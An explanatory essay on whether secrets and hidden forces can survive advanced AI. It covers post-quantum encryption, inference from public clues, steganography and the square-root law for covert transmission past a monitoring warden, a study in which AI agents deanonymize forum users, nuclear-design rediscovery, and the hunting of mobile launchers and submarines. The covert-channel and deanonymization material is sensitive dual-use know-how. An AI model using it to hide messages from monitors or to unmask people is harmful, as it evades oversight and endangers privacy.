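Experts disagree about where the attack may lead. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, told NPR that it matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas worried that later work could make it usable, and called this "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography". The review group expects researchers to improve the attack, but says nobody yet knows whether the improvements could ever threaten the real standards.

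### Hybrids, larger keys and replacement

The review group advises organisations to keep replacing RSA and elliptic curves. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it warns that delay would prolong reliance on systems that "can be broken with far fewer quantum resources" than the new attack needs. The group also recommends the highest security level each system can support, hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designs that let engineers replace a scheme quickly.

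A hybrid runs two key exchanges and mixes the results, so an enemy has to break both to get the key. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing within 25 years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The usual hybrid pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which protects the key if ML-KEM is suddenly broken on ordinary computers. Once a large quantum computer exists, the elliptic curve adds nothing and the key depends on ML-KEM alone. For a secret that must last 50 years, a better hybrid would combine ML-KEM with another scheme that resists quantum computers, such as one based on unstructured lattices, though its messages would be larger.

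Replacing an encryption scheme can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, so the army has to choose a strong scheme before it sends information that must stay secret for a long time.

American classified systems follow the advice on security levels. The NSA requires the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange and ML-DSA-87 for signatures, at every level of classification, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. But both rely on structured lattices, so a single mathematical discovery could weaken both. The review group asked NIST to prioritize standards with more varied foundations, even if they are less efficient.

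An army can also avoid public-key encryption for its orders by having couriers deliver 256-bit AES keys to the brigade, which strangers on the internet can't do. A year of daily keys takes up less than 12 kilobytes. With these keys, advances in breaking lattice or elliptic-curve encryption wouldn't help the enemy. The army would have to guard the keys against insiders like Walker, and destroy each one after use so that a later thief couldn't read old messages.

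### The warning about encryption in use

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA told the owners of military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Several AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official who said this discovery was separate from Anthropic's. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

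Officials have not said what the weaknesses are. Dasgupta (2026) reports in *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline* that cryptographers think the NSA's warning is about elliptic curves, and that from March 2027 Google Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on P-256.

A preprint from researchers in Bochum may be a public clue to whether encryption holds. According to a short Slovak news item on Root.cz, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the preprint claims a faster attack on elliptic curves using ordinary computers. For a curve with b-bit numbers, the attack would take 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps, where the O stands for an unknown constant factor in the exponent. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it builds on an October result from OpenAI and Anthropic that others are still checking.

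Whether this attack matters in practice depends on the constant in its exponent. For P-256, b is 256 and its logarithm to base 2 is 8, so b/(log b)^(1/4) is about 152. If the constant is 1, the attack takes 2¹⁵² steps and is slower than the existing attack. If it is 1/2, the attack takes 2⁷⁶ steps, which a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in less than a day. The preprint does not include a step count for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key with the method.

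A practical attack of this kind would be worse for old messages than any attack in the lattice papers, because the enemy wouldn't have to wait for a quantum computer. The enemy could read any recorded message whose key came from P-256 alone, but not traffic that had used a hybrid with ML-KEM.

### Algorithms, programs and keys

Cryptographers distinguish between a broken algorithm, a mistake in one program that uses it, and a stolen key, because each causes different damage and needs a different repair. News reports often say that someone has "broken encryption" when the algorithm is intact.

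A broken algorithm exposes the traffic of everyone who used it, including traffic recorded earlier, and the only remedy is a different algorithm, whereas a mistake in a program exposes only the people who run that program, and a patch can fix it for future use. In 2023, for example, headlines suggested that researchers had broken Kyber, which later became ML-KEM. Kumar (2023) explained in *Keep Calm and Carry On* that the researchers had measured unintended signals from a particular implementation to which they had special access, and had learned little about Kyber itself. A stolen key exposes whatever it protected. Someone can steal the key to a well-designed cipher, as Walker did, or leak it from an isolated computer in seconds.

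The AI results so far suggest that an adversary would do better to attack the programs and the keys than the cipher itself. The model that found exploitable flaws in cryptographic libraries gained a factor of at most 800 on a weakened form of AES. Even if the cipher has perfect secrecy, an intruder in the brigade's computer can read an order after the brigade decrypts it.

### What would change the verdict

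On present evidence, a correctly used one-time pad is safe from any adversary, and AES with 256-bit keys is safe from every published attack. Public-key encryption is good enough for orders that matter only for days. It is much riskier for protecting an informant's name for 75 years, because nobody knows which of the mathematical problems it relies on will still be hard to solve then.

An attack on an eighth round of AES would be a reason to worry, especially if it needed far fewer chosen messages than existing attacks. The outlook for ML-KEM would change if a quantum attack needed less computation than the best existing one at the key sizes people use, and an attack that did so on ordinary computers would be more serious still. If the method also worked on unstructured lattices, schemes built on them, which are the main alternative to ML-KEM, would lose their appeal. For elliptic curves,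 researchers could settle much of the doubt by recovering keys from curves of increasing size and publishing how long each took.

Evidence that encryption holds is harder to get, because a state that broke a cipher would try to hide it. AI companies could help by publishing their failed attacks, including how much computing they used and which ideas the models tried. A cipher that survived many attacks by several generations of models would deserve more trust than one that had survived only human experts, provided the models didn't give up as early as Mythos first did on AES.

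## Whether a secret can be worked out without being stolen

Encryption hides what a headquarters writes about its plan, but not the fuel orders, bridge repairs and driving practice the plan requires. An enemy can collect these signs and ask which plan would best explain them.

### Five clues

Suppose an enemy analyst has drawn up 100 possible dispersal plans, knows that one of them is real, and considers them equally likely. The odds that any particular plan is real are 1 to 99. The analyst checks one plan against five public clues, such as extra fuel deliveries to a rural depot and repairs to a small bridge nearby. Each clue is four times as likely to appear if the plan is real (80%) as if it isn't (20%).

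Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four for each independent clue:

(1/99) × 4⁵ = 1,024/99 ≈ 10.3

The odds that the plan is real are now about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. One clue alone would have raised the probability from 1% to only 4%.

Even for the real plan, the analyst sees all five clues only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A missing clue divides the odds that a plan is the real one by four. With four clues present and one missing, the probability that it is the real one is 39%.

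Clues that share a cause provide less evidence together than independent clues would. If a new logging company in the area explains the fuel deliveries, the bridge repairs and the other three clues, then seeing one of them makes the rest likely whether or not the missiles will go there. In the extreme case, the five clues count as one, and the probability stays at 4%. If the first clue multiplies the odds by four and each later one by only two, the probability reaches 39%. An analyst who wrongly treats the clues as independent will be 91% sure in both cases.

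### What no analysis can add

A more capable AI may notice clues that people miss, but it can't extract information that the clues don't contain. The data-processing inequality expresses this limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) defines the mutual information between a message and a text as the expected amount of uncertainty about the message that the text removes. For a secret S and a set of observations O, it is

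I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O),

where H(S) is the uncertainty before anyone looks and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

For example, 16 equally likely plans amount to 4 bits of uncertainty. If the fuel orders rule out 12 plans and leave 4 equally likely, 2 bits remain, so the orders contained 2 bits about the secret. Anyone who interprets the orders perfectly has a one-in-four chance of guessing the plan, and greater intelligence can't improve those odds.

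Now let A be the conclusion that an analyst draws from the observations alone. The inequality is

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; O).

This is because the conclusion follows from the observations, so it adds nothing for someone who already has them. The observations and the conclusion together therefore remove exactly I(S; O) of the uncertainty, and the conclusion alone can't remove more than that.

This limit applies even to a superhuman system, but a defender can easily overestimate how much protection it gives. The observations have to include everything the adversary can use, such as maps, old newspapers and knowledge of how armies behave, and each new camera adds to them. They may also contain much more information than people have extracted, for instance because nobody has had time to read millions of delivery records. The inequality also doesn't account for computing effort, which is all that protects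 a long message encrypted with AES. With perfect secrecy, the mutual information between the message and its encrypted form is zero, so more computing doesn't help.

If the brigade draws its hiding places by dice on the day, no earlier observation contains any information about the result.

### Messages that nobody notices

A burst of coded radio traffic is also a clue, so a state may want to hide that it is communicating. Steganography does this by concealing a message inside something ordinary. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) illustrates it with Simmons' prisoners' problem, in which a warden monitors the only channel between two prisoners, who must not arouse suspicion.

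In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well such a message is hidden. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the different things the warden would see in ordinary traffic, and P₁ the probabilities when the traffic carries hidden messages. The relative entropy between them is

D(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(x) log₂ [P₀(x)/P₁(x)].

D is the average weight of evidence in each item for a warden who knows both patterns. On the same scale, a clue that is four times as likely under one explanation as under the other is worth 2 bits. Under Cachin's definition, as *StegBlocks* (2015) sets it out, hidden messages are undetectable if D is zero.

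Suppose headquarters publishes an hourly weather report whose last digit is normally even 60% of the time. Headquarters hides one encrypted bit in each report by choosing an even digit for 0 and an odd digit for 1, so even digits now appear half the time. D is about 0.03 bits per report, so a single report provides almost no evidence. After 1,000 reports, the evidence is about 29 bits, or odds of hundreds of millions to one.

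Headquarters could avoid this by encoding its messages so that 60% of the digits are still even. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes how to do this for a broad class of ordinary traffic. The number of hidden bits per report can approach the entropy of the traffic, here 0.97 bits, while the warden sees exactly the usual pattern.

But headquarters has to know the usual pattern. If 63% of the digits are really even, an AI system that has studied years of earlier reports could notice the difference. It would need about five months of hourly reports to go from even odds to odds of a thousand to one. An adversary that models normal behaviour better than the sender does can therefore defeat a scheme that looks perfect to the sender.

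### The square-root law

A radio operator who is normally silent has no ordinary traffic to imitate, so they must hide a message in background noise. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that such a sender can hide only about √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel, where one use is one chance to send a number.

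The warden expects noise of average power σ², and a transmission adds a small power P. Each use gives the warden evidence roughly proportional to P²/σ⁴, so the total over n uses is proportional to nP²/σ⁴. To keep that total fixed as n grows, the sender must reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. When the signal is weak, the information the receiver gets from each use is proportional to P, so the total over n uses is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

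Let α be the chance of a false alarm when the sender is silent, and β the chance that the warden misses a real transmission. A warden who ignores the signal and tosses a coin has α + β = 1. The sender can keep α + β above 1 − ε for any small ε, even against the best possible test. If the sender tries to send more than the order of √n bits, then as n grows either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

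With ε = 0.1 and equal noise for the warden and the receiver, the paper's bound allows about 0.2√n bits in n uses of the channel, or about 200 bits in a million uses. Sending the 620 bits that give the positions of all 20 trucks would take about nine million uses, or nine seconds at a million uses a second. At the same million uses a second, a ten-gigabyte archive would take about five billion years. A hidden transmission, like a slow side channel, is therefore a far greater threat to short secrets than to archives.

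The proof assumes that the sender and receiver already share a secret, that the warden's channel is noisy, and that the sender knows a lower bound on that noise. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that on some channels the shared secret is unnecessary if the receiver hears the sender better than the warden does. It also describes an exception to the law, in which the sender can transmit at a steady rate by hiding messages in the timing of a queue.

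Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found the same square-root limit on channels that carry a fixed set of symbols. Their proof assumes that no mixture of the sender's other signals looks like silence to the warden. A sender who can imitate silence exactly is in the same position as headquarters with its weather reports.

### Names recovered from public text

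Language models can already recover facts that people thought they had left out of their writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes a test on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4.

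These people had not been trying to hide, so the test favoured the attacker. The researchers also used partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published. For the 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them to be right. They had no answer key, so they could not fully verify the matches.

In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches were right. The language models found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. The older method needs tidy data such as lists of cities and employers, but the models can work from ordinary conversation.

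Lermen and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals. Consistent with the data-processing inequality, the AI extracted more of the information already in the posts. The lower cost lets a foreign intelligence service examine every user of a forum near a missile base instead of a few suspects.

Low starting odds make the task harder, as they did for the 100 dispersal plans. Most people an intelligence service looks for may have no second account to find. The researchers estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the AI could find 9% of those matches while 90% of its answers were right. That would require it to wrongly match only about one in a million people who had no second account. The experiment included 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low. If the AI wrongly matched one in 5,000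 instead, fewer than one in 20 of its answers would be right. The researchers warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

Other experiments they review had mixed results. AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents, inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85 to 92% accuracy. But when Nyffenegger and colleagues asked models to identify the people in anonymised court decisions, even the best struggled.

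A guessed name is also easier to check than a guessed war plan. An agent that suspects someone can compare the posts with that person's career, but an analyst who has guessed the dispersal plan may have nothing to compare it with until the trucks move.

### What human investigators have found

Independent investigators uncovered state secrets before these models existed. In 2020 Russian agents poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Christo Grozev of Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, identified members of the team by comparing telephone records, flight records and Navalny's memories of his travels. One agent had switched on his phone near Navalny's hotel on the night of the poisoning. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* also credits Bellingcat with finding the agents who poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal and the Russian missile that shot down Flight MH17 over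 Ukraine.

These cases show that a small team can expose an operation that a major intelligence service wanted to hide. They don't show how often such attempts succeed, because investigators seldom publish their failures. The Navalny investigation also relied on leaked phone data, so someone had taken part of the evidence without permission.

Evidence doesn't help if analysts don't believe it. Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. An analyst noticed that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan, and Egypt warned that something big was coming. CSIS attributes the failure to cognitive bias. Under Bayes' rule, a mistaken starting belief can leave an analyst unconvinced by good evidence. With starting odds of 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 99, the five clues about the dispersal plan would leave an analyst only 9% sure.

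An AI system might weigh the clues more consistently, but it can also start from bad assumptions and may invent evidence. CSIS warns that a system would be exceedingly dangerous if it hallucinated preparations for a coup.

### Noise, false clues and silence

A defender might reply that the brigade could make the enemy's clues less useful by ordering fuel for places it will never use and repairing bridges at random. The clues would then appear more often for false plans, so each would be weaker evidence of the real one. The table is based on the assumption that each clue still appears 80% of the time for the real plan.

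| Chance of each clue if the plan is false | Factor by which each clue multiplies the odds | Enemy's confidence after five clues | Clues needed to reach 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 91% | 5 |
| 40% | 2 | 24% | 10 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 4% | 24 |
| 80% | 1 | 1% | No number is enough |

A moderate amount of noise works well against an enemy who can find only five independent clues, but less well against an AI system that can read every delivery record and find 24. Against the AI system, noise mostly delays discovery, which may be enough for a short-lived secret. Complete protection requires false plans to produce exactly the same clues as the real one, which is Cachin's condition. That could mean supplying every depot as if it were going to receive the missiles.

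False clues, such as planted records in a decoy archive, can lead the enemy to infer the wrong plan. They can help even if the enemy suspects a trick, because an analyst who thinks the army might have faked a fuel order has to give less weight to genuine orders too. But the enemy can check clues against other evidence, for instance by looking for the tanker lorries that a fuel order would require.

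A soldier who posts little is much harder to identify than one who posts every day. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's activity on Reddit, another discussion site, into two profiles and asked the AI to match them. The AI found 3% of the matches when the two profiles had only one film in common and 48% when they had ten or more. In both cases, 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

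However, going silent is itself a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If every driver in the brigade deletes their social media accounts in the same week, an enemy may draw a similar conclusion. The army would do better to set strict rules long before it has anything to hide, because a later change may be noticed and can't take back what an enemy has already copied.

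### Asking nature again

These methods don't protect technical knowledge in the same way. The data-processing inequality limits what an analyst can learn from a given set of observations, but a scientist can make new observations. Plutonium behaves the same in every country, so a state that hides its measurements can't stop others from repeating them.

In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two main American centres for designing nuclear weapons, began testing what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do with unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name came from the question of which country would be the next to get the bomb.

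The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The participants could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. A committee supervised them and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

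The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a lorry. After their last briefing at Livermore, the weapons designer James Frank told them that the device would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

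This is strong evidence that secrecy had not kept the basic design of a fission bomb out of reach. There are several reasons not to read more into it:

- The laboratory hired selectively, and Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done the same.
- The physicists reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their isolation may have been imperfect.
- Nobody built the device. Frank argued that the knowledge needed to make a weapon is much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints, partly because engineers learn some of it only through practice.
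- The physicists saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, without a test explosion.

American officials still protect the details. When the Department of Energy released the records, it withheld even the list of published works the physicists had used. Each item was public, but the list would show a newcomer what to read.

A similar dispute reached the courts in 1979. In an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine, the freelance journalist Howard Morland had claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a law that treats nuclear weapon information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (The Press, 1979) reported the magazine's reply that everything in the article was already public.

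Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the restricted information and extended the ban later that month. Others then published similar material, and the government abandoned the case. The article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The case is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the Livermore experiment, because a journalist's explanation of a principle is far less than a working design. But by going to court, officials gave readers reason to believe that Morland was close to the truth.

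### Rediscovery by AI

AI reduces the protection that comes from scattering facts across a huge literature. In 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His group had found the answer after years of work but had not published it. Within about two days, the system ranked the same answer first among its suggestions. Penadés later explained that parts of the answer had been published separately, including in his group's earlier work, and that the system had put them together.

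The Penadés result is a single case, and the person who asked the question knew the answer. A state trying to rediscover a weapon secret may not know which question to ask, and it would have to test each suggestion. Still, the result suggests that withholding a reading list, as the Department of Energy did, will protect less than it used to.

Mathematical secrets may be easier to work out, because a computer can often check the answer. If an intelligence agency had discovered the weakness in HAWK before Mythos did and kept it for its own use, an outsider could now find it with about $100,000 of computing, without stealing anything.

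Suppose a secret depends on a discovery that 20 groups in the world could make, each with an independent 0.5% chance of making it in a year. After about seven years, there would be an even chance that at least one group had made it. If AI let 200 groups search equally well, that would take about eight months. The real change could be smaller, because many groups would use the same few models and their chances would not be independent.

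Secrets also differ in how much an outsider can do after working them out. A state that finds a practical attack on a cipher can begin reading recorded messages the same day, but one that works out a bomb design still needs the plutonium. The Livermore report identified plutonium as the largest expense, estimating $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

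## Whether military forces can stay hidden

An enemy who learns where a submarine is can attack it the same day, whereas a state that has worked out a bomb design still has to build the bomb. An enemy can also detect forces without any written record of where they are, because trucks reflect radar and submarines make noise.

### Why nuclear deterrence depends on hiding

States try to deter a nuclear attack by threatening to strike back. The threat is credible only if enough of their weapons would survive the attack, and hidden weapons are more likely to survive because the enemy doesn't know where to aim. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press explains why this has usually favoured the side that hides. Nuclear weapons are small, and each does so much damage that an attacker who wants to disarm a state has to destroy nearly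 all of them. Missing a single missile launcher can make the attack fail, whereas an intruder in a computer network needs to find only one way in.

Experts disagree about how many weapons have to survive. According to Press, some think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost any leader. Others want retaliation to be certain, because deterrence also has to work on a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Most of them worry when weapons become easier to find. One reason is that, as Horowitz (2026) suggests, states that doubt they could strike back are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

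### The case that hiding is failing

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known version of this case. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. States have protected their missiles by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, and building so many that some would survive an attack. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made silos less protective and better sensors are making missiles harder to hide, while states have cut their arsenals since the Cold War.

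*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. (Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), published two months earlier, gave the 2017 figure as 80%.) For two warheads from land-based Minuteman missiles aimed at the same silo, Press estimates that the chance rose from 79% to 96%. Against 200 silos, the 1985 missiles would leave about 42 intact and the newer ones about eight. Greater accuracy also makes it practical to send a third warhead. If it were as effective as each of the first two and independent of them, fewer than two silos would be left.

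Silos don't move, so secrecy does little to protect them. If they are no longer safe, a state has to rely more on weapons the enemy can't locate. Lieber and Press point out that in the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones that can watch one place for many hours, and ground sensors that pick up the vibration of passing vehicles. Press adds that AI now helps pick out hidden and moving targets from all this data.

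Lieber and Press also mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds the mapping impressive but thinks it may give readers an exaggerated picture, because Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

Cost is another limit that AI might remove. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A related essay by pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state with a lead in AI could then afford enough satellites to look for every launcher and submarine. The necessary technologies are already known, according to the essay, but are too expensive or slow to deploy on that scale.

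Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI consider what would happen to submarines if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it does now. Ten years would then bring a hundred years of progress at today's rate, so by 2040 navies would have the science they would otherwise have expected around 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines is due to retire about 50 years before 2130, but in this scenario the science would arrive before that submarine's first deployment.

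This is a supposition. Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predicting timelines, and they give no evidence that sensing will speed up tenfold. Even after a century's worth of scientific progress, people would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. Both sides would also benefit, since the same AI could help engineers make submarines quieter.

### Decoys

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that deceives at least as much as the side that searches. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view as AI acting like a "fog of war machine", which would allow nuclear deterrence to hold. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book lists some ways to deceive, including false radio signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes. Geist also thinks total awareness of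 a battlefield is impossible in principle, because any machine has to reason from uncertain evidence.

Military forces can use physical decoys to hide real weapons. Suppose the missile brigade hides its 20 launchers among 180 decoys, and the enemy's AI sees all 200 objects and has to decide which are real. It flags a real launcher 90% of the time and a decoy 10% of the time, so on average it flags 18 launchers and 18 decoys and misses two launchers. The enemy now has 36 targets, half of them fake, and if it destroys them all, two launchers can still fire.

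Those averages make the enemy's position look better than it is. At 90% detection, the enemy has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding all 20 launchers. At 99%, the chance is 82%, and to be 95% sure of finding them all, the enemy would need a detection rate of about 99.7%. The attacker therefore has to be nearly perfect here, whereas in software repair the defending army does.

A second sensor would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If the enemy attacks everything that either sensor flags, it misses only 0.2 launchers on average, although it also fires at about 34 decoys. But the brigade can build decoys that fool both sensors, for example with a metal frame that resembles a launcher on radar and a heater that resembles one to an infrared camera.

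Press replies that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise, so decoys should become less convincing as AI systems train on more examples of real launchers. This is plausible for decoys the enemy has watched for years, but less so for new ones that the brigade brings out on the first day of a war, since no AI has trained on those. The brigade can also test new decoys in advance against its own AI, though it has to guess which sensors the enemy will use. Press's strongest point may be that even people who doubt AI's powers concede that commanders will feel less sure their forces are safe.

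Real launchers can serve the same purpose as decoys if there are enough of them. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports that North Korea has over 200 launchers for its shorter-range missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and has prepared to produce more. An enemy with a 99% chance of finding each of 200 launchers would still miss two on average and would have only a 13% chance of finding them all.

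### Ten minutes

Even a correct sighting soon goes out of date. Suppose a satellite spots one of the launchers and a missile arrives ten minutes later. At 30 km/h the launcher can drive 5 kilometres in that time, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. A conventional warhead that destroys launchers within 100 metres covers about 0.03 square kilometres, so the enemy would need some 2,500 of them to cover the circle. A nuclear warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres would cover a little over a third of it.

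The area grows with the square of the delay, so the attacker gains a great deal from striking quickly. If the missile arrived one minute after the sighting, the circle would shrink to less than one square kilometre. Roads also help the attacker. A heavy launcher that can't leave the only road through a valley has 10 kilometres of road to hide on instead of 79 square kilometres of forest.

The attacker could avoid the problem by watching the launcher continuously and correcting the missile's aim in flight. But Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally don't accept outside signals, partly because an enemy could use the same channel to attack the weapon. One expert told him that if enemies let their nuclear weapons receive such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". An attacker who relies on live data therefore takes on some of the defender's software risks.

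Jeffrey Lewis, who studies North Korea's weapons, raised a related doubt in 2017 when he asked Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much satellite data reliably and get it to the right people in time. AI has since become much better at that kind of work, which weakens this objection. His other objection, that the North Koreans would find countermeasures, still applies.

Recent public evidence covers bases better than launchers in the field. In 2025 CSIS published the first detailed open-source study of Sinpung-dong, an undeclared North Korean base about 27 kilometres from the Chinese border. The base probably holds six to nine intercontinental missiles with their launchers. Analysts can thus find a large secret site in satellite photographs, but the photographs don't show where the launchers would be ten minutes after leaving it.

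### Finding a submarine

Light and radar don't penetrate far into seawater, so navies mainly use passive sonar to listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick (2025), who cites the collision in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond.

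Part of his argument concerns the arithmetic of searching. Suppose a hunter moves at 10 km/h and hears any submarine within 10 kilometres on either side. It sweeps 4,800 square kilometres a day and would need nearly six years to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean once. A moving submarine may also slip into water that the hunter has already searched. If T is the time for one complete sweep, the chance of having met the submarine by time t is roughly

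P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T).

Reaching 95% takes about three sweeps, or 17 years. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres. An attacker would have to find all the submarines at about the same time and then track each one.

Cheap hardware could matter because, by these numbers, a hundred hunters working independently would reach 95% in about two months. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes how swarms of AI-guided underwater drones could do this, though it calls sending data through deep water in real time a distant prospect. Stefanick doubts that drones could follow a submarine for long, because they typically lack its endurance and may reveal themselves when they report back.

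A wide search also creates false alarms. If the sensors make a million decisions an hour and wrongly report a submarine once in every 100,000, they produce 240 false alarms a day. Making them less sensitive reduces that number but lets more real submarines go unnoticed. Tracking programs combine successive reports into tracks, but false reports can also form convincing tracks. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. Like the data-processing inequality, this limit applies to a superhuman AI using the same sensors.

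Submarines may be getting harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that as the oceans warm, the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine is shrinking in most of the areas it examined.

Hunters can instead use active sonar, sending out a loud pulse and listening for the echo. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it has time to leave. Submarines also disturb the water, the sea surface and the Earth's magnetic field. According to Stefanick, the magnetic effects are detectable only nearby, and no available evidence shows that radar satellites can reliably find a slow, deep submarine by its wake.

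Russia and China keep their missile submarines in guarded waters near home, called bastions, where aircraft, ships and seabed sensors look for intruders, so they rely less on the size of the ocean to hide them. If those sensors are four times as likely as an American attack submarine to make the first detection in any given hour, they will find the American submarine first 80% of the time. The United States also had only about 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

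### Where the forecasts disagree

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) is the most recent of these assessments and among the most reassuring. It compares quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only using AI to process passive sonar improves detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

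By contrast, David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, a university in London, wrote in 2025 that the oceans may become as transparent to sensors by the 2030s as the skies became to radar, because AI will combine signals from many transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and uncrewed boats. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. It also cites two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, who caution that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020), an earlier pessimistic forecast, gave a later date than Stupples. It judged that the oceans would probably be transparent by the 2050s, using a model that it described as inherently subjective.

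Stupples and Stefanick differ mainly over whether a large network can overcome the weaknesses of its individual sensors. Stupples thinks AI can do this by combining their data. Stefanick agrees that independent sensors help, but he also considers wartime problems such as failed communications, infrequent coverage, jamming and decoys. His objections are more specific than Stupples's forecast, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a network that keeps track of missile submarines across an ocean. Cote (2019) points out that fears of transparent oceans have come and gone before, and calls the current ones unfounded, at least for the United States.

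But some of Stefanick's obstacles are physical and others are economic. Ocean noise will still be there in 2040 whatever AI does, but the price of ten thousand sensors might no longer be an obstacle. If progress sped up tenfold, his 20-year forecast would have to hold through the equivalent of 200 years of research at the ordinary pace, and the economic obstacles would probably disappear before the physical ones.

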